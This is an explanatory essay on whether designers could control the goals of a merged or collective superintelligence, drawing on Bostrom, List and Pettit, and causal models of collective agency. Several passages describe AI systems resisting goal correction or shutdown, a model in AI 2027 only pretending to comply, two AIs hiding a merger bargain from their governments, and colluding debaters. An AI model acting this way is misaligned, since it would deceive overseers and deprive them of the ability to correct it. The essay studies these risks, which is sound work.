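# Whether designers can control the goals of a merged or collective superintelligence

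## What a merged or collective superintelligence is, and what controlling its goals would mean

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. It might arise when several AI systems merge into one, or when many AI agents (programs that act over many steps toward some goal) work together as an organised whole, though writers on the subject have mostly pictured a single machine built by one laboratory. The designers of a merged or collective system are the people and organisations that build, train and connect its parts. The goals they choose for each part may not determine the goals of the whole, a problem that the builder of a single machine does not have. Nobody has shown that a merged or collective superintelligence exists, so the debate rests on arguments about future systems and on experiments with far weaker present ones.

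### What counts as superintelligence

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills. The definition leaves open how the intellect is implemented, so it could be a set of networked computers. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do many things that no individual can, they are not intellects. They are also worse than a single brain at some tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

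*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice at any speed, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it does best on tasks that split into parts its members can work on at the same time. Adding members or organising them better improves it. Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually produce the others. This matters for control because a collective good enough at research could design a single successor, and the collective's goals would then shape the successor's.

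The summary also raises a doubt about whether the collective form adds anything. A group needs a task it can divide, has more communication overhead, and can never act as a unit as fast as a comparable sped-up mind. The fast mind should therefore do at least as well at everything. Groups do bring varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could also vary its approach from one hour to the next.

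Firms are the closest thing today to a collective superintelligence, but they fall well short of it. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the work can be divided into pieces that individual people can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, though Einstein did.

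Bostrom also measures collectives against other collectives. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from his book a definition that requires the system to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, including the best human organisations, across many very general domains. The standard therefore changes over time, and Bostrom remarks that humanity's present collective intelligence might come near to superintelligence when compared with a Pleistocene baseline.

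Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define the bar more concretely in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly from Google DeepMind. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. An "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) should at least reliably beat a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They set the bar this high partly to avoid having to say whether millions of interacting copies of a system are one individual or many.

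### Merged systems, collectives and joined minds

A merged superintelligence is a single system formed from several earlier ones, which give up their separate goals or cease to exist. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes such a merger. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs use a peace agreement between their governments to conceal a bargain, and a new system, Consensus-1, inherits the values of both. A merger might combine the systems' utility functions, which represent their goals numerically.

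Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds such a bargain implausible because the two AIs in the story have very unequal power and negotiation has its own difficulties. Gatlen adds that an advanced AI might hesitate to create even its direct successor without a strong guarantee that the successor would share its values. These are reasons to doubt that a merger would happen, but they don't show what goals the merged system would pursue if it did.

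An arrangement can look like a merger without being one. A comment under *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a related scenario, describes a Consensus-1 that polices a treaty. The treaty limits one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, and a robotic police force deals with violations. The rivals still exist and have their own goals, so the arrangement is more like a state than a single mind.

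In a collective superintelligence, the agents stay distinct and act together as an organisation or a swarm. A swarm is a large number of agents that share messages and divide work without a fixed hierarchy. Less capable swarms already exist. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The futurist Ramez Naam wrote in an October 2026 essay that around 10,000 agents worked concurrently during an 88-hour run. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, such agents create their own structures to suit the task, whereas OpenAI's public diagrams of multi-agent systems in 2025 showed a strict formal hierarchy.

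A merged or collective superintelligence could also include human minds, joined to each other or to machines. A summary of *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* describes human–AI "centaurs", composite actors in which a person and an AI system think together. A modest example would be a person who plans and checks a proof while an AI system searches for the steps. At the extreme, AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* notes that a human with enough technological augmentation could count as superintelligent. In all these cases, some of the parts already have values that no designer gave them.

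The boundary between a merged system and a collective may be unclear for software. Bostrom considers agents that swap memories, download skills and rewrite their own architecture in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He suggests that a population of such agents might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons, and that it might be better to sort its processes by the final values they serve than by bodies or memories.

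### Goals, and how present models acquire them

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal. A system with the final goal of computing digits of pi would seek electricity and chips as instrumental goals. Theorists often write an agent's final goals as a utility function *U*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

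EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of each outcome if the agent does *a*. Suppose one plan brings a utility of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while a riskier plan brings 20 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The expected utilities are 9 and 10, so the agent takes the riskier plan. The formula works for any *U*, and a designer who wanted to choose the agent's goals would have to choose *U*.

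Developers train today's models instead of writing down a *U*. They begin with pretraining, in which a large neural network learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. They then fine-tune the model, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages, often built on synthetic tasks, have started to use as much computation as pretraining or more. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said in interviews that the company sometimes trains its models among other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to achieve objectives together.

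Several developers also write down the behaviour they intend, Anthropic in a constitution and OpenAI in a Model Spec. Training can use such a text in various ways, for example by having another model grade answers against it. The text records what the developers intend, but training may produce different tendencies, so they have to test how closely the model matches it. A system is aligned, in this sense, if what it pursues matches what its designers intend. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, as a forum summary describes it, a company trains each generation of models on specifications and oversees it internally, but ends up with a model, Agent-4, that only pretends to comply. The scenario is not evidence about real training, but it illustrates how the goal a model acquires can differ from the written one.

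### Four questions about control

Controlling the goals of a merged or collective superintelligence includes setting the goals of the whole, foreseeing what they will be, keeping them stable, and correcting them later. Designers may be able to do some of these but not others.

It is sometimes possible to predict a system's goals even if nobody set them. Bostrom's 2012 paper gives three grounds for prediction, and only the first depends on design. If the designers are competent enough to engineer a goal that the system stably pursues, anyone who knows what they want can predict what it will pursue. Second, a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of the original, so someone who knew that person could predict them, though Bostrom adds that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives. Third, almost any goal gives a capable agent instrumental reasons to keep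 existing and to keep its goals, so an observer can guess at some intermediate aims without knowing the final goal. This third kind of prediction is limited because it leaves out what the agent ultimately aims to achieve.

Designers can also give a system a disposition without foreseeing what it will lead to. OpenAI trained its models to cooperate, and in July 2026 hundreds of its agents organised themselves into teams without being prompted during an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

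The more stable a system's goals are, the harder they are to correct. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Suppose the designers of the pi system set its goal deliberately, predicted it correctly and made it stable, but a year later decide they would rather have the machine work on medicine. The change would mean computing fewer digits of pi, so a capable system would have a reason to resist it. Such a system lacks corrigibility, a readiness to let its designers correct it, change it or shut it down. By contrast, a current model may behave in ways nobody foresaw, but its developer can withdraw and retrain it.

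Bostrom lists situations in which an agent would have reason to change its own final goals, and one of them applies directly to mergers. An agent may miss out on a beneficial agreement because its potential partners do not trust it to keep its word. If it can change its goals in a way that others can verify, it could make keeping its commitments a final goal, which would make the agreement possible. But the same ability would undo any goal stability its original designers had achieved. Two AIs, each faithfully pursuing the goals its own company gave it, might each find that the best way to pursue those goals was to agree to give up part of them.

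In a collective, the questions can also have different answers for the members and for the group. A company may be able to correct its own agents by retraining them, but have no way to correct what they do together with other companies' agents.

### Whether many agents add up to a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues treat collectives as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, alongside more computing power, new kinds of algorithm and AI systems that improve AI. They call the route plausible but don't estimate how likely it is. A research institute can solve problems that no single polymath could, and they argue that a network of specialised AGI agents might likewise do more than any of its members could alone. Such a network could be designed, or it could emerge from a market in which agents buy and sell services. AI agents could exchange information at much higher bandwidth than people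 can. An AGI chief executive could, more or less literally, talk to every employee, so the firm would need fewer layers of management.

The same report leaves large gaps in the argument. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from the diversity that comes with specialisation. According to the report, specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, with the same general model given different instructions, and the gains often come from parallel work alone. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical models can achieve the synergies of a varied human team.

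Five Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a related idea, "Patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence appears first in a network of specialised agents, models and tools. According to the Russian-language news report *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), they argue that agents can split up a hard problem and check each other's errors, and that several cheap specialists may cost less than one universal model. They concede that there is no convincing evidence yet of a system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI may still arrive as a single model.

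A paper from the research organisation RAND goes much further and claims that a distributed superintelligence already exists, because models and agents, as they multiply and coordinate, collectively achieve what no single model can. That is probably true of them, but it is a low bar, since a coffee chain also achieves what no single employee can. To meet Bostrom's definition, the models and agents together would have to vastly outperform every existing organisation across many general domains, and outdoing any single model does not show that they do. RAND also makes the practical point that governing a few leading laboratories leaves out millions of other models and agents, which does not depend on whether they amount to a superintelligence.

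Naam's essay is the main empirical challenge to the collective route. He accepts that extra agents add speed. But he argues that in the clearest evidence from larger teams, the ability to solve harder problems grows logarithmically with the number of agents, or even more slowly, and may level off. Under logarithmic growth, every tenfold increase in agents brings the same improvement.

In a milder case, output grows as the number of agents raised to a power *α* below 1. Doubling output then takes 2^(1/*α*) times as many agents: 4 times as many if *α* is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. The forecasts that Naam criticises assume much higher returns from adding labour. In one illustrative model, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling effective research labour makes software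 improve about 2.6 times as fast.

Naam explains that the Navier–Stokes run does not settle the matter because knowing that 10,000 agents ran does not show what the last 9,000 contributed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar point about research in general: forecasters need to know both how quickly technology produces more research effort and how quickly it improves our ability to use that effort in parallel.

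More anecdotal evidence suggests that coordination slows groups down. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* reports an informal test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a society in a video game. The colony never thrived. At one point, four agents took 11 minutes to decide who should have sole charge of fertilizer, when the colony had one piece of bone meal to spread on one block of wheat. One game is weak evidence about mathematics or engineering, but the result fits a complaint in the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) that people who reason from human collective intelligence to AI collective intelligence forget how often groups make their members stupider.

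Naam calls the experiments imperfect and the data thinner than he would like, and he allows that the returns may change. They might, since OpenAI's training for cooperation is recent and Understanding AI reports that earlier attempts to get AI agents to cooperate had not worked very well. Naam's evidence also concerns the number of agents more than their quality. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, and find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence. Naam's curves do not refute that, because part of the gain in their scenario comes from speed.

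Collectives are therefore a plausible route to superintelligence, but the evidence does not yet make them a likely one if their members stay at the level of present models. The prospects look better if the members also improve. The host of the blog that carried Naam's essay wonders in the introduction how much the limits on swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. Members that each outperformed human experts would need much less help from cooperation to meet Bostrom's standard.

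## When a group has goals of its own

People often talk about groups as if they had goals. The sentence "Microsoft intends to increase profits" could be shorthand for what the company's managers, directors or shareholders intend. If so, there are no goals to set beyond those of the members. But if the company can pursue a goal of its own, the members' goals may not determine that goal.

### List and Pettit on group agents

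The philosophers List and Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group agency* that some groups have goals in their own right. They hold that such groups are agents over and above their individual members, and that law, morality and the social sciences should take account of this.

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes the world to be. It has motivational states, which encode how it would like the world to be. And it can act on its surroundings to pursue what it wants, in line with what it believes. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get some meets all three conditions. A company that keeps accounts, sets a sales target and moves staff to meet it plausibly does too. The conditions don't depend on what the agent is made of, and List suggests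 that we can view a group agent as an artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware instead of electronics.

He argues that if we cannot make sense of a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, much as physicists accept electromagnetic fields because their explanations need them. Economists apply the same rational-actor models to firms as to people, and a profit-maximising firm may fit the picture of a self-interested utility maximiser better than any human does.

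This is a fairly demanding test. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Cooperation is not enough either. Workers on strike share an intention and produce a joint effect, but in List's view the agents are still the individual workers. But a group agent's members may fight over what the group should do, as long as observers still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does overall.

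List argues, from a problem about voting, that a group's view on a question need not be a function, such as the majority, of its members' views on that same question. He accepts that the members' attitudes, together with the way the group is organised, determine the group's attitudes. A sceptic who says that a group acts only through its members, so a complete account of the members would make the group's goals redundant, could be answered in this way.

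### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three AI agents have to decide whether to take some action. Their designer has told them to act only if the action is both safe and authorised. They vote as follows:

| | Is it safe? | Is it authorised? | Should the group act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | no (2 to 1) |

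Each agent applies the instruction correctly to its own views, but majorities conclude that the action is safe, that it is authorised, and that the group should not take it, which together violate the instruction. The designer therefore needs a further rule to get a decision. Under a conclusion-driven rule, the group votes only on the action, and it refrains. Under a premise-driven rule, the group votes on safety and authorisation and lets those results settle the matter, so it acts, although two of its three members think it should not. The designer's choice of voting rule thus decides what the group does, even when the agents, their views and their instructions stay the same.

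List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had found it earlier in courts with several judges, who may have to decide both whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it. List and Pettit give a more extreme example, in which three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so every condition wins 2 to 1, and under a premise-driven rule the company gives up the pay rise. This is the best answer to the sceptic, because all three owners oppose the group's decision.

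The conflict is not rare. Two yes-or-no questions allow four combinations of views, so three agents can vote in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. Six of these produce the dilemma, or about 9% if all are equally likely. In a large group whose members form their views independently and at random, the figure approaches 25%. Real agents are not random, and copies of one model will often agree, so a designer can conclude only that the problem is likely to come up.

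A cleverer voting rule would not remove it. List and Pettit prove that no rule can satisfy all of the following demands when a group judges logically connected propositions:

- It works for any combination of views the members might hold, provided that each member is rational.
- It gives no member special weight.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the group's view on each depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way every time.
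- It always produces a rational set of group views, meaning one that takes a side on every question, contains no contradiction, and includes whatever follows from the views in it.

Majority voting meets the first three demands but not the last. A designer has to give up at least one, and what the group does will depend on which. If one agent has the authority to decide, the group adopts that agent's views, which are consistent. The premise-driven rule keeps the members equal but gives some propositions priority, and somebody has to choose which ones. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about what should count as a premise. An agent that was sure the group should not act could reason backwards and conclude that the action must be either unsafe or unauthorised.

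Another option is to require a supermajority. If a group votes on *k* propositions and accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support, contradictions cannot arise. The table has three propositions, so the threshold is more than two thirds, which a group of three can meet only by unanimous vote. The agents would then reach no view on safety, authorisation or the action, and what happened next would depend on the designer's default.

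The problem also disappears if the members' views are similar enough in structure. Suppose the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then gives the group the middle member's views. Agents A, B and C cannot be lined up this way.

This is fairly encouraging for designers, since they can write down and enforce a voting rule. But today's swarms tend to organise themselves, and a swarm that chooses its own procedure also determines what it will do when its members disagree. Control also gets harder over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, it must either follow its earlier votes or revise them. A long-running collective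 would likewise build up commitments that constrain it, whatever its current members think.

The dilemma shows that a group's decisions can differ from its members' views, but not that the group has a goal. A goal would have to appear as a pattern across many decisions, including decisions made when circumstances have changed.

### A causal test for collective agency

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this idea into a definition. A group is a collective agent if a simpler causal model, with one rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts what the group does. The prediction has to hold both when the group is left alone and when somebody intervenes, for instance by changing what its members want or how their actions affect the world. Interventions are needed because many different goals will fit a record of past behaviour,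 and changing the circumstances shows which still fit.

The definition compares a detailed model, which contains every member of the group, with a simple model, which contains a single agent. Each model separates what happens (an action, a reward) from the mechanisms behind it (the policy that selects the action, the process that produces the reward). An agent is a part of the model whose policy adapts rationally to the other mechanisms. In the main version of the theory, this means the agent always picks a policy with the highest expected utility, given those mechanisms.

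Two translations link the models. One, *τ*, converts detailed outcomes into simple ones. The other, *ω*, converts interventions. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention *y* that the translation covers,

P(*τ*(*V*) after *y*) = P(*V*\* after *ω*(*y*))

where *V* stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and *V*\* for those in the simple one. In other words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the real group and then summarises the result, or summarises first and intervenes on the imagined single agent.

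The main example is a common reinforcement learning design called actor-critic. The actor chooses an action *a*, which leads to a state of the world and then to a reward *r*. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and *q*(*a*) is its prediction for the chosen one. The actor's utility is *q*(*a*), so its goal is a high prediction. The critic's utility is −(*r* − *q*(*a*))², so its goal is an accurate prediction, and neither has the goal of maximising the reward itself.

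Suppose action 1 leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and action 2 does so with probability 0.8. The good state pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the bad state does so with probability 0.1. The critic's best predictions are the expected rewards:

*q*(1) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

*q*(2) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

The actor picks action 2. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.45 and 0.20, and the actor switches to action 1. In both cases the pair does what a single agent maximising *r* would do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the probabilities in the example, so the pair counts as a collective agent whose goal is the reward.

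According to a standard test for incentives, neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence the state of the world, but the pair does, because the state determines the reward. An auditor who cleared each component separately would therefore miss an incentive of the whole system. In this example, at least, the goal that emerges is the one the designers wanted, and they got it by connecting two parts that each pursue something else. But the proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly even for actions the actor never takes. A critic that learns only from what the actor has tried could be wrong about other actions, and the pair would then stop behaving like a reward maximiser.

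### When a group cannot be an agent

The same framework can sometimes show that a group is not an agent. The paper calls an agent non-trivial if its behaviour changes in at least some cases when the mechanisms around it change. One proposition states that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member's policy stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and the simple model keeps every distinction in the information on which the group's decision depends. The simple model must also be rich enough that every intervention on it corresponds to some real intervention on the group. Roughly, if the members never adapt, the group cannot adapt either, unless the simple model leaves out some of what the members respond to.

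Such a guarantee could be useful in AI safety via debate, where two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method fails if the debaters collude, which would in effect make them one agent with its own aim. Eric Drexler's proposal to replace a single superintelligence with many narrow AI services also depends on the services not forming an unwanted agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could provide assurance in such cases, but they call their proposition a first example and the theory incomplete. The proposition's conditions are also hard to meet, because a designer would need to know that no member adjusts its policy to the others, and learning agents constantly make such adjustments.

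### Countries as agents

Most groups will fall somewhere between a perfect collective agent and no agent at all. To measure the degree, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much pollution *q* to produce, and each citizen has the utility function

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *Q* is the pollution of all five countries together. The number *a* measures how much the citizen gains from the country's own pollution, while *b* and *d* measure the costs of national and worldwide pollution. The numbers differ from citizen to citizen.

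The simple model replaces the 1,000 citizens with five agents, one per country. Each has a utility function of the same shape with its own numbers *A*, *B* and *D*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the country's best choice:

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*) × *Q*

The researchers then lowered the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the countries, and tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline was to predict that an intervention would change nothing. They tried three voting rules:

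- Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level that maximises its citizens' total utility.
- Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote.
- Under random dictator, the country draws one citizen at random, whose preferences decide.

| Voting rule | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Change in error |
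|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG figure is the least informative of the three because adding up utility functions of this shape gives another function of the same shape. The country therefore fits the single-agent model exactly, and the remaining error comes from the trained translation. (Harsanyi's theorem gives weighted sums of utilities a similar role when AI systems merge.) Median voting doesn't guarantee such a fit, so its 88.6% is better evidence that an ordinary voting rule can make a divided population behave like one agent.

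Under the random dictator rule, the country follows somebody's consistent preferences in any single vote, but they are different preferences each time, so it has no lasting goal. Part of the forecasting error would remain for any forecaster who did not know which citizen the draw would pick. The researchers attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning a translation for this rule, which does not prove that none exists. They also chose simplicity over realism throughout. Still, the comparison supports what the discursive dilemma suggested, because the citizens were the same under all three rules and the rule determined whether their country behaved as if it had a goal.

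### A market, an ant colony, a firm and a thousand copies

The two accounts often agree, but they can give different answers for a market. In the textbook case of many small buyers and sellers, trade continues until no further exchange would benefit both sides, which is also the point where the total gains from trade are largest. A single agent that aimed to maximise those gains would buy and sell the same amounts, and would react in the same way if frost destroyed part of the crop. Such a market could therefore pass the causal test, although a market dominated by one seller would not maximise the total gains. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets as groups that may seem like agents even though their members want different things. List's conditions are harder for a market to meet. Prices carry information, so they might count as a kind of belief, but it is hard to find anything in a market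 that encodes a desire for larger gains from trade.

To test whether an ant colony is an agent, one could block a trail or move the food and see whether the colony's foraging shifts as a single food-maximising agent's would. The proposition about fixed policies does not rule out such a shift, even though each ant follows fairly simple rules. A description of the colony usually leaves out details to which the ants respond, such as the strength of each scent trail, so the colony can appear to adapt although no ant has changed its rules. Whether a colony is an agent may therefore depend on how much detail the description includes.

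A firm is the clearest case. It meets List's conditions, and economists routinely predict how firms will respond to taxes or new competitors by assuming that they seek profit. An analyst could test whether the goal belongs to the firm by replacing its chief executive. If the firm still pursues profit in much the same way, the goal was probably not the executive's alone. List adds that a firm's actions are not all attributable to its founders. Founders are responsible for the firm's design, and managers for what they knowingly carry out, but their combined responsibility may not cover everything the firm has done. He cites the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppy safety procedures throughout the company, yet no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

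A thousand copies of one model are the case closest to present swarms. If each copy is answering a different customer, they are no more a group agent than List's pedestrians are. Giving them a shared goal might not make them one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents with the same utility function, each of which picks 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both pick 1, 1 if both pick 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are at 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, so modeling the pair as a single agent gives the wrong prediction, and the pair is not a collective agent.

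That changes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick 1, and the pair passes the test. Copies might reach the same result more directly by expecting identical systems to choose alike. Jørgensen and colleagues note that interaction between copies may call for other notions of rationality, but leave this to future work. Their method also describes agents that have settled into stable strategies, so it is of little use for studying a swarm whose members are still adjusting to each other.

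Some experimental evidence suggests that instructions affect whether agents form an integrated group. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of language-model agents play a guessing game in which they could not message each other and received very little feedback about the group. He used measures from information theory to check whether each group had structure beyond that of its separate members. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between the agents, and Riedl concludes that prompt design can turn a mere aggregate into an integrated collective. A coordinated group does not necessarily have a goal of its own, since it may only be pursuing the task in its prompt. But if prompts have this effect, a customer who deploys a thousand copies of a model could turn them into something like a group agent without the model's developer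 knowing.

### Is predicting a goal the same as finding one?

An obvious objection to the causal definition is that it makes everything an agent. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, so even a rock would count as perfectly rational. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that such a description makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. They introduce the term "non-trivial agent" partly to exclude such cases. A rock doesn't qualify because it behaves the same way when its surroundings change.

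This condition is not enough to solve the problem, though. A system that changed its behaviour haphazardly would also meet it, because a constant utility function fits haphazard changes too. To be useful, a utility function must be specific enough that the group's behaviour could contradict it. The simulation meets this standard, because the country model made definite forecasts, and under random dictator they were worse than predicting no change.

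List raises a deeper objection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as an intentional agent if we can usefully and extensively predict it by treating it as one. List accepts successful prediction as good evidence of agency, but he thinks an agent must actually have beliefs, desires and the capacity to act on them. A group might behave exactly as if it wanted something while nothing in it encoded that desire. Jørgensen and colleagues do not dispute this. They say their definition does not capture everything philosophers mean by agency, and offer it as a starting point.

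The disagreement hardly matters for predicting what a collective will do next, but it matters much more for changing what the collective pursues. If a group stores its goal in something like a company charter or a file that every agent in a swarm reads, designers can look for it there and rewrite it. If the goal exists only as a pattern in how the members respond to one another, as in a market, there is nothing to rewrite, so designers would have to change the members or the rules that connect them, then run the test again to see what the group now pursues.

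## The argument that its goals would be indifferent to human interests

Most of the literature on the dangers of superintelligence concerns a single machine. Its central argument is that such a machine would probably harm people because its goals gave it no reason to spare them. The argument has four premises:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Designers cannot reliably install the final goal they intend.
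3. Most final goals give a capable agent reasons to acquire resources and to resist attempts to change it or shut it down.
4. A superintelligence acting on those reasons would harm humans, even without any hostility towards them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom calls the claim about intelligence the orthogonality thesis and the claim about resources and resistance the instrumental convergence thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An agent can use that skill to count grains of sand or to cure a disease, so he concludes that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. There are small exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have the memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wanted to be unintelligent and so would not stay intelligent for long.

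The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom accepts that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he thinks it would probably be technically easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

Even the pi machine would need things from the world. Bostrom expects a wide range of agents to try to stay in existence, keep their goals, and seek better reasoning, better technology and more resources. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose, and a self-copying probe could gather them across space for little more than the cost of the first launch. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Humans might try to stop such a machine, and they are also made of matter it could use. Petersen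 (2020), in *Machines learning values*, compares the resulting harm to what builders do to anthills on a construction site.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the strongest current version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that sufficiently intelligent AIs will develop lasting goals only loosely connected to their training, that these goals will conflict with human survival, and that humanity would easily lose the conflict. Bostrom's paper treats a harmful goal as a danger that careful design might avoid, but Yudkowsky and Soares think designers using present methods will almost certainly fail to avoid it.

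### Indifference, hostility and mild concern

The difference between these attitudes is easiest to see in a utility function. Suppose a machine maximises

*U* = *D* + *wH*

where *D* measures digits of pi, *H* measures human welfare, and *w* is the weight the machine gives to that welfare. A hostile machine has a negative *w*. It would spend resources on hurting people even if they were no obstacle to it, and it might keep them alive to do so. An indifferent machine has a *w* of zero, and harms people only when this gets it more digits. If *w* is small but positive, the machine has mild concern.

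Whether mild concern for humans would help them depends on how the machine values each extra unit of resources. Suppose the machine controls all resources and gives humans a share *s*. If digits and welfare both grow in proportion to resources, the machine's utility is *U* = (1 − *s*) + *ws*, where *w* is the weight it places on human welfare. For any *w* below 1, the machine does best by giving humans nothing, just as an indifferent machine would.

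But the first resources people receive may improve their welfare far more than later ones. If a machine maximizes *U* = (1 − *s*) + *w* ln *s*, where *s* is the share of resources it leaves to humans and *w* is the weight it gives their welfare, setting the derivative to zero gives *s* = *w*. A machine with a weight of one millionth would leave humans a millionth of everything, which could be a great deal. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines keeping the Milky Way for humans and giving the rest of the accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, to some other purpose. On these assumptions, a weight of one hundred-billionth would be enough for the machine to leave humans the Milky Way.

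The calculation assumes that people pose no threat. If the machine feared that free humans might build a rival, it could keep them alive but powerless.

On their book's website, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that how much weight the machine gives human welfare is a lesser problem than its maximising its own idea of that welfare. It might grant any wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences could also distort its concern for humans. Human conservationists might edit parasites that cause agony out of nature if they could, and an AI that liked to preserve humans might edit humans for similar reasons.

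This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that any concern for humans would be enough. It is a weaker argument for extinction, since humans survive in several of the examples, although in conditions that few would choose. The general claim that a system must care about people in almost exactly the right way is also disputed. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, compares a nearly correct set of values to a phone number with one wrong digit, but notes that how fragile values are in this way is controversial.

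### Can designers install the goal they intend?

Developers can reward a model for what it does, but they cannot directly give it a desire to help people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce strange inner preferences. A model that earned approval in training might later get more of it by drugging people. Or it might acquire a preference that matched human interests during training. Once it had more power, it might best satisfy that preference with something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

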